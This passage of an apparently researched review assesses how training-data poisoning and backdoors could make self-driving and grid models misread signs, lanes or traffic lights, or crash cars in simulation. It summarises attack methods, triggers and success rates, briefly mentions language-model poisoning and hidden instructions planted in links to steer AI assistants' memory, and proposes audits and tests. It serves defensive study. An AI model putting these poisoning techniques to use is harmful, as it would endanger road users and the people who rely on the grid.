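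Later research has extended the idea. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers developers who can trust neither the pre-trained image model nor their own dataset, and reports that existing defences have serious limitations in that case. Two other papers study world models, which predict how a scene will change and pass the prediction to a controller that chooses an action. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the attacker corrupts only the pre-trained world model, and the victim trains a new controller for it on clean data. *BadDreamer* (2026) puts a backdoor in a video world model for driving, where a false prediction can influence the car's planned path.

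Almost half of the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey adapted models from third parties, which suggests that this route matters in practice. An attacker would still have to publish a model that a carmaker wanted, or tamper with one it already used.

### Roads, labels and meters

A company that trains on recordings from its own cars controls the stored recordings, but it doesn't control the streets where they are made. Anyone can put an object beside a road and wait for a car to record it. On a busy route, one object could appear in hundreds of recordings, so the attacker would not have to create each example separately.

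However, an attacker who stages scenes on the road does not choose how they are labeled. If someone puts a small mark on a stop sign and the company's annotators correctly label the pictures "stop sign", those pictures train the model to recognize a marked stop sign as a stop sign, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attacker therefore needs clean-label poisoning, which uses correctly labeled examples and typically takes more of them than poisoning with false labels. The company also has to select those recordings for training from everything its cars collect, and an outsider is unlikely to know how it does so.

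A dishonest labeller can call a stop sign a speed limit sign but usually cannot add a trigger to the image, so a labeller acting alone is better placed to cause general damage than to plant a backdoor. If several people label each picture independently, the honest ones can outvote the dishonest one. Souly and colleagues mention that language-model developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the web.

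How much an attacker can distort load forecasts depends on whether they can reach the utility's central archive or only individual meters. Suppose a million households each use one kilowatt at six in the evening, for a total of 1,000 megawatts. If an attacker doubles the recorded consumption of 1,000 homes, the total rises by one megawatt, or 0.1%. Tampering with meters one at a time would therefore hardly affect the forecast for the whole area, though it could distort the forecast for a single street. An intruder who can edit the archive can change the total directly.

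Weather data comes from fewer sources. A utility may rely on one provider and a few weather stations, so one false temperature record could affect the forecast for a whole city, and the same provider may supply other utilities. To poison the training data, an attacker would have to alter the historical record that the utility trains on. Changing only today's temperature would be a test-time attack, unless the utility later added the false reading to its archive.

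### Training shared among many parties

Federated learning seems vulnerable to poisoning because the central server never sees the participants' data. *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024) lists proposals to use it at every stage of electricity supply. Owners of wind and solar plants could forecast their output together, grid operators could train models to locate faults, and household smart meters could jointly learn to predict consumption. The survey also finds a large gap between research on attacks and defences and the practical use of that research in grids.

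Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, tested poisoning under conditions closer to those of commercial systems. Earlier work had often assumed that an attacker controlled up to a quarter of the participants. That would be 250 million phones for Google's phone keyboard, which had about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of participants in such a system.

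At that level, data poisoning did little harm even though the server simply averaged the updates. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% on small photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. With existing defences, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when the attacker controlled 1% of participants.

One of the defences is very simple. The server sets a maximum length $\tau$ for each update, treated as a list of numbers, and shrinks any update that exceeds it. If the attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ participants in a round, their updates can contribute at most

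$$\frac{m\tau}{n}$$

to the average. One participant in 1,000 can therefore contribute no more than a thousandth of $\tau$ in that round, however extreme its data is. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute also worked well.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in groups of up to 100 companies that had signed contracts with one another, even without a defence. They thought attackers were unlikely to tamper with the updates directly, because such companies maintain their software professionally.

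A network of household meters would resemble the first case and a group of utilities would resemble the second, so these results count against the view that sharing training makes grid models easy to poison. But they cover only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, and none of the three datasets concerns electricity. A drop of two percentage points in average accuracy may also matter more for a grid if the errors fall on the coldest evening of the year. Professional maintenance is less reassuring when the attacker is a state, because hackers have already broken into Ukrainian utilities.

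Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves warn that small losses in accuracy can go unnoticed. A company that has never seen its model reach 85% accuracy will assume that 82% is the best the model can do.

### Insiders and known cases

Employees can bypass many of these obstacles because their work requires access to data and code. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model. TechNode (2024) reported that the company then sued the former intern for about $1.1 million. ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code over two months because of a dispute about resource allocation, but said the interference had not affected official projects. The company's claims concern code, not data, but they show that a major developer believed one of its own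 staff had sabotaged training.

Confirmed cases of data poisoning are harder to find. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four prominent cases:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through their conversations with it.
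- In 2023, researchers showed that attackers could poison Wikipedia snapshots and LAION.
- The Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation, has placed manipulated content online, including on Wikipedia, where AI developers may collect it.
- In 2018, researchers poisoned data for a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

Some of these cases support the claim better than others. Tay is the clearest example of outsiders changing a public system through what it learned from them. The second and fourth cases were research, and in the second, Carlini and colleagues altered no public data. The Pravda network has published false material on a large scale, but a developer still has to train on that material for it to affect a model.

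Other reports also provide less direct evidence than they seem to. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors for large AI models. The summary is machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official view. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in web links so that AI assistants would recommend their products. Microsoft called this "AI recommendation poisoning", but the instructions changed the information an assistant had stored about a user, not its training data.

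None of these cases involves a model that drives a car or runs part of a power grid. The closest are the self-driving errors reported in Grosse and colleagues' survey, but the respondents doubted that these were deliberate. The lack of a known case is somewhat reassuring, and would be more so if companies routinely looked for poisoning and published what they found.

### What would settle the question

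It is unclear how tightly carmakers and grid operators restrict access to their training data. Grosse and colleagues' survey provides little information about either industry. CISA advises keeping track of who can change training data, but that isn't evidence that operators do so.

Developers could partly answer this question by disclosing, for each model that affects driving or grid operation, which data came from outside and which people and companies could alter it. They would also need to name any pre-trained model they used and state which layers they retrained. A utility could also disclose whether it trains on raw control-room measurements and who supplies its weather records. Companies could disclose all of this without publishing the data itself.

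Such a statement would describe the pipeline as the company understands it, so an independent auditor should also test the pipeline itself. Without corrupting any data, Carlini and colleagues measured how many downloads an attacker could have reached, and an auditor could take a similar approach. With the company's consent, the auditor could send harmless, recognisable examples through each outside route, such as a labelling contractor or a batch of test meters, and count how many reached the final training set. The auditor would keep those examples out of any model the company put into use.

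If a share $r$ of the submitted examples reached the training set, and an attack on that model needed $k$ of them there, an attacker would have to submit about $k/r$. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test examples got through, so that $r$ is 2%. An attack that needed 250 would then take about 12,500 submissions, which a company might well notice. If 900 got through, the same attack would take fewer than 280 submissions. Finding $k$ would take separate experiments on the company's own kind of model, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were measured on language models.

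An audit of the routes outsiders could use to corrupt training data would not catch an employee with legitimate access. To catch one, the auditor would need records of every change to the data, labels and training code, kept where the people making the changes could not edit them. Regulators could also require companies to report suspected tampering with training, including cases they caught before release.

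## Can poisoning make a car misread signs and traffic lights?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that corrupted training data can make a model misread road signs, often in more than 90% of test images. Most of these tests used stored images, but a few groups also photographed real signs, and one tested traffic-light recognition on images from a driving simulator. According to *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022), an attack must also work in the physical world, and keep working as the light, weather, distance and angle change, before it threatens a car. If the car combines its cameras with lidar or radar, the attack must work despite those extra sensors too.

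### BadNets and the marked stop sign

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used 8,612 images of US road signs and a detector that finds the signs in a picture and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training images, digitally added a small mark to the stop signs, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Depending on which of three marks they used, the trained model read 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits.

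On unmarked signs, the three backdoored models averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. But in one of the backdoored models, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a developer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the problem.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's score for one picture, not the attack's success rate. An attack that worked on only half of all real signs would still have an even chance of succeeding in a single photograph.

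They then tested whether a backdoor would survive adapting the US model to Swedish signs. They kept the early layers and retrained the last three on clean Swedish images. The adapted model classified 74.9% of unmarked signs correctly, but only 61.6% of marked ones. Part of this gap comes from the mark itself, which makes any sign slightly harder to read. A Swedish model built from a US model without the backdoor also lost accuracy on marked signs, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of the gap.

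The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 25%, which comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that responded to the mark, which reduced accuracy to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on unmarked signs. An attacker would have to edit the model itself to do this, because corrupted data alone would not be enough. In both versions, the Swedish model made more mistakes on marked signs, but the attacker did not choose which mistakes, unlike in the attack by Yao and colleagues.

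*BadNets* also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, either a company that trains the model for the developer or someone who offers a finished model for download. Such an attacker can change the training settings as well as the data. The experiment shows that a sign detector can contain a backdoor while working almost normally, but it doesn't show that an outsider could put one there by supplying a few images.

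A backdoor gives an attacker much more choice of error than a test-time attack does, because it matters little whether the sign and what it is misread as look alike. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes test-time attacks on classifiers of German and US signs. Of the changes tested, turning a stop sign into a speed limit was the hardest, probably because the two signs look so different. Gu and colleagues used a backdoor to produce the same error in more than 90% of cases.

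### Damaging the whole model

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to make a model misread signs in general, without a trigger. They left every label correct and changed the training images only slightly. Their method makes the images easier for the model to learn. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le b}\;\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

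where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\ell$ the loss. The change to the image is $\delta$, and $b$ limits its size so that people are unlikely to notice it.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues used one faint pattern for each class of sign. A model can reach a very low loss by recognising the patterns, so it learns little about the signs themselves. It then fails on signs on the road, which do not have the patterns.

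The strongest changes tested were slightly visible. They reduced accuracy on clean test images from 99.90% to 10.6% on a German dataset with 43 classes of sign, and from 98.56% to 25.18% on a Chinese dataset with 58 classes. Barely visible changes reduced accuracy to 52.10% on the German signs and 70.26% on the Chinese ones.

The group then converted the poisoned images to greyscale, altered their brightness and hue, or inverted their colours before training, which disrupted the patterns but left the signs recognisable. Accuracy on the German signs rose from 10.6% to 96.05%. Adversarial training, which takes more computation and trains a model on deliberately altered images, raised it to 91.52%. A separate model that sorted images into clean and poisoned was right more than 99% of the time. However, it was trained on examples of the same attack, so the test does not show how well it would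 recognise a different one.

A more basic weakness, which Hapuarachchi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attack works only if the attacker poisons the entire training set. When they poisoned 95% of the German images, the model's accuracy stayed above 90%. The remaining 5% amounts to about 1,570 images, which a carmaker could easily collect with its own vehicles. A developer who tested the poisoned model on a few hundred clean images would also see at once that it did not work. The attack behind the drop to 10.6%, the most dramatic figure in this literature, is therefore one of the least likely to get past a competent developer.

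### Triggers made of light, paint and glass

A bright sticker on a stop sign is easy to see, so a road worker may remove it before the intended car arrives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*FRBAT*, AAAI, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by marking a sign with a trigger in transparent ink that glows only under an ultraviolet lamp. With the lamp off, people saw nothing unusual and the model read the sign correctly.

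The attacker in this experiment only supplies training data and knows nothing about the model. Wu and colleagues added an image of the glowing ink to 5% of the training images and gave them all the same false label. They tested four network designs on signs from Germany, Belgium and China. The average success rate on stored images was 97.08% for the German signs, 96.96% for the Belgian and 97.57% for the Chinese.

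The Chinese result is hard to interpret because the models were poor to begin with. One network design, trained on clean data, classified only 67.70% of the Chinese signs correctly. Hapuarachchi and colleagues reached 98.56% with the same design, although the two groups may have divided the images differently. A carmaker would be unlikely to use a model that misclassified about a third of signs.

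When the poisoning rate was reduced to 1%, the attack with the same network design still succeeded 91.08% of the time on the German signs and 72.77% on the Chinese, but only 8.82% on the Belgian. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the German dataset being much larger, so that 1% of it is more images. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

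For the physical test, Wu and colleagues put a sign on a tripod and photographed it from one to four metres away, at angles of up to 25 degrees. At night, the success rate was at least 90% up to three metres and between 50% and 100% at four. In daylight, it was at least 90% up to two metres, but the ink was not clearly visible from farther away. All the reported rates are multiples of ten, which suggests the group took few photographs from each position.

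These distances are very short for a car. Stopping from a speed $v$ with steady braking $a$ takes a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking moderately, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, so it would have to recognise a stop sign from at least eight times the greatest distance in the test, which was four metres. If it read the sign correctly at 40 metres and misread it at four, it would probably have begun braking long before the error.

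Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, used triggers that people might see but would be unlikely to suspect. One was a particular kind of chipped paint on the sign, and the other was a coloured filter in front of the car's camera, which shifted the colours of everything the camera recorded. The attacker again provides data to a developer but has no control over training.

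A backdoor triggered by chipped paint could easily be discovered, because many old signs have damaged paint. In the first version of the attack, randomly placed chips activated the backdoor between 80% and 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore added correctly labelled images of signs with random damage, which trained the model to ignore such damage. Random chips then activated the backdoor at most 0.05% of the time. The paper reports a poisoning rate of 5%, but the extra images made up another 5% of the data, so an attacker has to supply about 10% in total.

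On stored images, the paint attack succeeded 96.07% to 99.70% of the time, and the filter attack 96.52% to 98.78%. Jiang and colleagues then imitated the chipped paint on ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs. The success rate was 91.5% to 93.5%, depending on the model and its training data. With three real filters, it was 90.5% to 96.2%. This is far more evidence than the single picture in *BadNets*, but the 1,000 photographs show only ten signs, and photographs of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. The paper does not describe a test from a moving car.

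To use the filter, an attacker needs physical access to the car, which the success rate does not take into account. Someone who can reach the camera could also cover it, without poisoning any data. The car or its driver would be less likely to notice the backdoor, though, because Jiang and colleagues designed it to change the reading of only one type of sign, while covering the camera affects everything it sees.

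Some defences worked against the ultraviolet trigger, but not consistently. Wu and colleagues found that retraining on a small set of clean images left the attack's success rate above 85% on all three datasets. A more elaborate repair method reduced it from 94.52% to 0.52% on the German signs, but only from 95.29% to 93.86% on the Belgian signs.

### Finding a small sign in a wide scene

The ultraviolet, paint and filter experiments all used classifiers, which are much simpler than a car's full vision system. A classifier usually receives an image already cropped to a single sign. A car first needs a detector to find the sign in a wide view of the road, where a distant sign and any mark on it cover only a few pixels.

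According to *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), earlier backdoors in object detectors worked well only on digital images because they did not account for physical conditions. The paper proposes varying the trigger's size during training to imitate different distances, and training the model to respond to the trigger even in distorted images. It reports that the resulting backdoor worked in digital, simulated and real-world tests.

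*FIGhost* (2025) also uses fluorescent ink, but puts the backdoor in object detectors and in models that process both images and language. It reports that the attack worked in real-world conditions and against several possible defences. In *DETOUR* (2026), the trigger is an ordinary mug, which the detector learns from many viewpoints so that the backdoor works from different distances and directions.

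This work weakens one objection to the attacks, that a trigger pasted onto a stored image might stop working when the distance or angle changes. Researchers can train for those changes, just as carmakers train their models to recognise a sign from many positions. This work doesn't show how an attacker would get enough of these images into a carmaker's data, or whether the carmaker's own training would weaken the backdoor.

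### Teaching a false association at traffic lights

*Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a paper on test-time attacks, notes that researchers have done much less work on attacks against neural networks that recognise traffic lights than against those that recognise signs. Some of the existing traffic light attacks shine a laser at the car's camera to make a red light look green, which does not involve the training data.

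*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) used the driving simulator CARLA to study poisoning by an attacker who stages scenes on the road but cannot choose the labels. A traffic-light classifier was 99.57% accurate in the simulated town where it was trained but only 65.51% accurate in a second town with different surroundings, so the developer retrained it on images from the second town.

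During this retraining, the attacker showed pictures of animals on electronic billboards next to some of the traffic lights. Each colour of light had its own animal, and the picture changed whenever the light did. After training, the attacker swapped the pictures so that the animal the model had seen with green lights appeared with red ones.

No label was false at any point. When the light was red, the honest human labeller wrote "red", and the image showed exactly what was on the road. At the junctions with billboards, however, two different rules fitted the training data equally well:

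$$y=c \qquad\text{and}\qquad y=m(b)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $c$ is the colour of the light, $b$ is the picture on the billboard and $m$ is the attacker's chosen pairing of pictures with colours. Training therefore does not favour the first rule there, and the second may be easier to learn because a billboard is larger than a traffic light. When the attacker changes $m$, the first rule still works, but the second gives the wrong answer every time.

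Patel and colleagues varied how many of the town's 37 traffic lights had a billboard during retraining. They then tested the model with the pictures swapped, first at the same lights and then across the whole town.

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy across the town |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% |
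| 37 | 33.89% | 33.89% |

With clean retraining, the model scored 98.25% in the second town with billboards in view, so the billboards alone did not confuse it. The first few poisoned lights caused much of the drop. Three lowered the score at their own junctions by about 21 percentage points, and going from three to 18 lowered it by another 15. The simulated car recorded 60 images a second, so the poisoned dataset contained an average of about 1,000 images per light.

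Even with billboards at every light, the model did not rely on them completely, or it would have scored close to zero after the swap, when every picture pointed to the wrong colour. The false association also carried over to junctions that had no billboard during training, and it persisted when Patel and colleagues moved the billboards by a few metres.

Retraining more of a pre-trained network can remove a backdoor inherited with it, but this defence works only if the new data is clean. In *Bait and Switch*, the new data is poisoned, so retraining more of the network makes the attack more damaging. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.66% when the developer retrained about a fifth of the parameters and 62.41% when the developer retrained all of them.

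An attacker would find this hard to do in a real city. They would need to know where a company was collecting its training data, control screens beside several traffic lights there, and synchronize them with the signals. They would need the screens again later, when the trained cars arrived. Training on images from dozens of cities would also weaken the false association, although *Bait and Switch* did not measure by how much.

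The design of the vision system matters even more. The classifier in the experiment received images that included the billboard. If a system first located the traffic light and then classified only that small part of the image, its classifier could not learn from the billboard. An end-to-end system that uses the whole scene would not have this protection.

The accuracy figures also don't show which mistakes the model made. Reading a green light as red could make a car stop unexpectedly, while reading red as green could send it into crossing traffic, but each counts as one error. Patel and colleagues tested the classifier on images recorded in a simulator. They did not run a closed-loop test, in which the classifier's answers would control the simulated car.

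### Poisoned rain removal

Raindrops on a camera lens make other road users and signs harder to recognise. One solution is to have a generative model produce a new version of the image without the drops, which then goes to the recognition software. Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned such a model so that it also turned red traffic lights green in the image.

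A rain-removal model learns from pairs of images, one with raindrops and one without, with the clean image in effect serving as the label. Ding and colleagues altered 6.25% of the pairs by adding a red light to the rainy image and a green light in the same place in the clean one. The model learned to turn the red light green as well as remove the rain. It still removed rain almost as well as an unpoisoned model, so a developer who tested only that would see little wrong.

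The basic version of the attack has no trigger in the usual sense, because the model learns to change red lights in any image it processes. Rain matters only because a car might not use the model in dry weather. Ding and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which the light changed only if a particular cartoon pattern appeared with it.

They measured the effect by comparing images. If $S_{\text{in}}$ is the similarity between the original red light and the green light the attacker wanted, and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the similarity after processing, the score is

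$$\frac{S_{\text{out}}-S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{out}}}$$

The score for the traffic light was 65.6%, meaning the processed light was almost three times as similar to the green target as the original was. When the same kind of model changed a speed limit sign from 30 to 80 km/h, the score was only 9.47%, which may be partly because the two signs already look alike. Neither score measures how often a car's recognition software would read the new image as the attacker intended, and Ding and colleagues do not report that rate. All their tests used stored images.

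The attack still matters because every component that receives the model's processed image gets the same false picture. Even an uncorrupted traffic-light classifier that is working properly could report a green light that does not exist. Replacing or retraining the classifier would not help, but comparing its answer with one based on the unprocessed camera image might, unless rain had made that image unreadable.

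### From stored images to a moving car

The tests varied in how closely they resembled driving. Many of the stored images used in the tests came from cameras on cars, but the researchers added the triggers digitally afterwards.

| Setting | Work | Training data altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Gu and colleagues | Not stated for signs | 90.3–94.2% of marked stop signs read as speed limits |
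| Stored images | Hapuarachchi and colleagues | 100% | Accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6%; changed training restored 96.05% |
| Stored images | Wu and colleagues | 5% | About 97% success on each of three datasets |
| Stored images | Jiang and colleagues | 5%, plus 5% with random triggers and correct labels | 96.07–99.70% success |
| Stored images | Ding and colleagues | 6.25% | Red lights turned green; no success rate |
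| Simulator images | Patel and colleagues | Scenes at 3 to 37 of 37 lights | Accuracy at those lights fell from 98.25% to between 77% and 33.89% |
| Real or printed signs | Gu and colleagues | Not stated for signs | One photograph, misread |
| Real or printed signs | Wu and colleagues | 5% | 50–100% success at night, up to four metres |
| Real or printed signs | Jiang and colleagues | 5%, plus 5% with random triggers and correct labels | 91.5–93.5% with paint, 90.5–96.2% with filters |
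| Moving car on a road | None of these six | – | – |

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a production car misread a sign or traffic light because of poisoned training data. The six experiments used research models and mostly public datasets. The researchers put the corrupted images directly into the training set and did not have to get past a carmaker's selection of recordings, labelling checks or pre-release tests. Researchers have tried test-time attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars already on sale, but those systems had not learned from poisoned data. When Fernández Llorca and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no poisoning incident involving self-driving vehicles from the media or earlier research.

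A carmaker could test this without putting anyone at risk by training two copies of its current model, one on its normal data and one on data with a small number of poisoned examples. As in an audit of the data pipeline, the poisoned examples would have to enter from outside and go through the company's usual filtering. If the filters removed them all, that would also be a useful finding.

The company would then drive past marked and unmarked signs on a closed track, at different speeds and in different weather, and record what the cameras saw. Engineers could run both models on the recordings afterwards, so the poisoned one would never control a car. The comparison needs all four combinations of model and sign, because a mark can make a sign harder to read even for a clean model. If $E$ is the share of approaches on which a model misreads the sign, the effect of the poisoning is

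$$(E_{\text{poisoned, marked}}-E_{\text{poisoned, unmarked}})-(E_{\text{clean, marked}}-E_{\text{clean, unmarked}})$$

Gu and colleagues used stored images to test a backdoor that caused random errors. Their clean model misread 10.0% of unmarked signs and 18.0% of marked ones, a difference of 8.0 percentage points. The backdoored model misread 13.6% of unmarked signs and 98.7% of marked ones, a difference of 85.1 points. The poisoning therefore increased the mark's effect on the error rate by about 77 points.

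In track tests, each approach to a sign should count once, however many images the camera takes. An approach should count as a misreading only if the system passed the wrong sign to the planner while the car still needed that information to brake in time. If a marked sign caused no misreadings in 300 independent approaches, the true rate would probably be below 1%, whereas ten approaches without a misreading could not rule out a rate of 25%.

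## Poisoning of lane keeping, prediction and driving decisions

A self-driving car estimates its position in the lane many times a second and steers by the result, whereas it has to read a stop sign only once per junction. Researchers have planted backdoors in lane detection and in the later stages of prediction, planning and control. In a few of these experiments, the corrupted software controlled a moving vehicle, unlike in the sign and traffic-light experiments.

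### Lane detection

A lane detector takes a camera image and returns each lane line as a list of points. Annotators draw the points used as training labels. Because these labels are positions rather than categories, an attacker can move the lines but cannot swap one class for another.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) described their attack in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* as the first backdoor attack on lane detection. The trigger was a particular arrangement of traffic cones. They assumed the attacker was a dishonest data vendor or labelling contractor who had no control over training and did not know which type of lane detector the developer would use. They digitally added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew the lane lines to point the wrong way.

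They measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lines. With 20 poisoned images, about 0.6% of the training set, the cones changed the direction by an average of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees, depending on the detector. Clean models were at most 3.1 degrees off with the same cones in view. A car travelling ten metres at 20 degrees off course would end up about 3.4 metres to one side, nearly the width of a lane. Using 100 poisoned images instead of 20 made little difference for most detectors.

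A reviewer could spot the redrawn lines, so Han and colleagues also built a version with correct labels. Developers usually shrink images before training, and the software calculates each pixel of the small image from a few pixels of the large one. The researchers changed those few pixels so that the large image showed a right-hand bend and the small one showed a left-hand bend with cones. The labels matched the large image, which an annotator would check. This attack shifted the direction by 21.3 to 34.9 degrees on average. The attacker must know which shrinking method the developer uses or prepare images for each common one, and a developer could see the change by looking at the shrunken images.

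Han and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on a Baidu Apollo vehicle and a smaller unmanned vehicle. In one run, the smaller vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees. This was a closed-loop demonstration, but the paper does not report how many runs succeeded or failed.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, assumed an attacker with more knowledge, including access to the original training data and the detector's design. They used an image generator to paint a traffic cone or a patch of mud into 10% of the training images. One version of the attack was meant to move every lane line sideways by 60 pixels in images 1,640 pixels wide. Its success rate against one of the detectors was about 74% on dataset images with a painted trigger.

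In 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, taken by day and at night, the rate fell to 57%. The paper defines this rate as the share of points along the lane lines that ended up where the attacker wanted them, not the share of photographs in which the attack worked. The same 57% could come from 57 photographs in which every point moved or from 100 in which just over half did, and a car might respond very differently in the two cases.

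Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to not retraining the model on images from the physical setting. The 74% was measured on images from the same collection as the training data, with triggers painted by the same generator, whereas the photographs showed real cones on roads the model had never seen. To do better, an attacker would probably have to include photographs of real cones in the poisoned data, taken in conditions similar to those the target car would meet. Artificial rain, blur or obstructions reduced the rate further, to between 45% and 49%, while the rate on 50 photographs of real mud was 62%.

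Poisoning 1% of the training set (177 images) instead of 10% still gave a rate of 64% on dataset images. Retraining the model on clean data for 50 passes only reduced the rate from 74% to 64%. However, all of these tests used still images, so they do not show whether a car would leave its lane.

### Other vehicles' paths

In training, a prediction model receives the first part of a vehicle's recorded path and predicts the rest, so the label is what the vehicle did next. A dishonest annotator therefore has less opportunity to falsify labels than in lane detection, and the attacker needs a way to supply or edit the recordings.

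Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2024) attacked the prediction stage in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. According to *BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, this backdoor causes a driving system to mispredict the paths of other road users. For example, if the system predicts that the car ahead will keep moving when that car is about to brake, the planner may leave too small a gap.

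The system makes new predictions many times a second, so a false one is dangerous only if the error persists until the car no longer has room to react. Developers can also check predictions more easily than most other outputs, because they can see what actually happened a few seconds later. A company could compare each predicted path with the real one and look for large errors that recur in similar situations, although by then the trigger would already have appeared on the road.

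### A controller that amplifies one rhythm

For steering and speed, many cars use controllers with only a few adjustable numbers. A common type, the PID controller, calculates each command from the error now, the errors so far and the latest change in the error:

$$u_k=K_p e_k+K_i T_s\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

In adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, $e_k$ is the difference between the measured gap and the desired one, $T_s$ is the time between measurements and $u_k$ is the acceleration command. An engineer only has to choose the three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. A second type of controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), can also use measurements such as relative speed, and its gains minimise a combined measure of error and control effort.

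Engineers often use software to calculate these gains from recorded driving data. Burbano and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) poisoned that data. The resulting controller keeps a normal distance in ordinary driving but overreacts when the car in front speeds up and slows down in one particular rhythm. Similarly, small pushes on a swing add up only if they match the swing's rhythm.

In simplified form, the attacker solves

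$$\max_{\Delta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\lvert G_{D+\Delta}(\omega)\rvert$$

where $D$ is the clean driving data, $\Delta$ is the attacker's change to it and $\omega$ is the rhythm of a disturbance. $\lvert G_{D+\Delta}(\omega)\rvert$ is the factor by which a car tuned on the altered data amplifies a disturbance with that rhythm. The attacker may change only part of the data, and each value only slightly. The controller must also remain stable, because engineers would immediately reject one that made the car swing back and forth on its own.

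The changes can be very small. Burbano and colleagues altered 10% of the data for a lane-keeping controller, changing no value by more than 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset. The greatest amplification rose from 1 (no amplification) to 2.5. With a limit of 0.04%, it rose only to 1.13.

To do this in practice, an attacker would have to tamper with the data loggers in a company's test cars or corrupt data from an outside supplier. They would also need a model of how the car moves and need to know how the company calculates the gains. Later, someone would have to produce the rhythm on the road.

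### Crashes in simulation and in the laboratory

The cruise-control tests were closed-loop and used CARLA, the simulator from the traffic-light experiment. Three cars drove in a line at 72 to 104 km/h. The attacker drove the first car, the second had a clean controller and the third had the backdoor. The second car copied the attacker's pattern of speed changes and so passed it on to the third, which then crashed into the second while the attacker drove away.

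In one run at 72 km/h, the third car kept braking after the traffic ahead had begun to accelerate, then sped up to 100 km/h as the traffic slowed again. It hit the second car with a speed difference of about 19 km/h.

| Test | Manoeuvre by the leading vehicle | Crashes with a clean controller | Crashes with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars, PID | Up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| Simulated cars, LQR | Up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
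| Simulated cars, both types | 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory robots | Speed changes of 0.25 m/s | 0% | 50% |
| Laboratory robots | Speed changes of 0.5 or 0.75 m/s | 0% | 100% |

The 100% crash rate the paper reports for cruise control therefore applies only when the leading car accelerates and brakes quite hard. The attacker does not have to keep the rhythm exactly. Random variations of up to 0.6 m/s² in the leading car's acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes, while variations of up to 1 m/s² reduced it to about 60% of the original.

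The simulated cars had no separate system to avoid collisions or detect unusual behaviour. Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could partly protect a car. A real car with the same poisoned controller might therefore crash less often than the simulated ones.

In lane keeping, the trigger was a series of patches on the road that made the car's estimate of its position swing from side to side. The paper's figure of 62% for this test is easy to misread as a share of trials. In fact it is the distance by which the car crossed the lane line, as a percentage of the car's width:

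$$\text{encroachment}=\frac{\lvert e_{\max}\rvert-e_b}{W}\times 100\%$$

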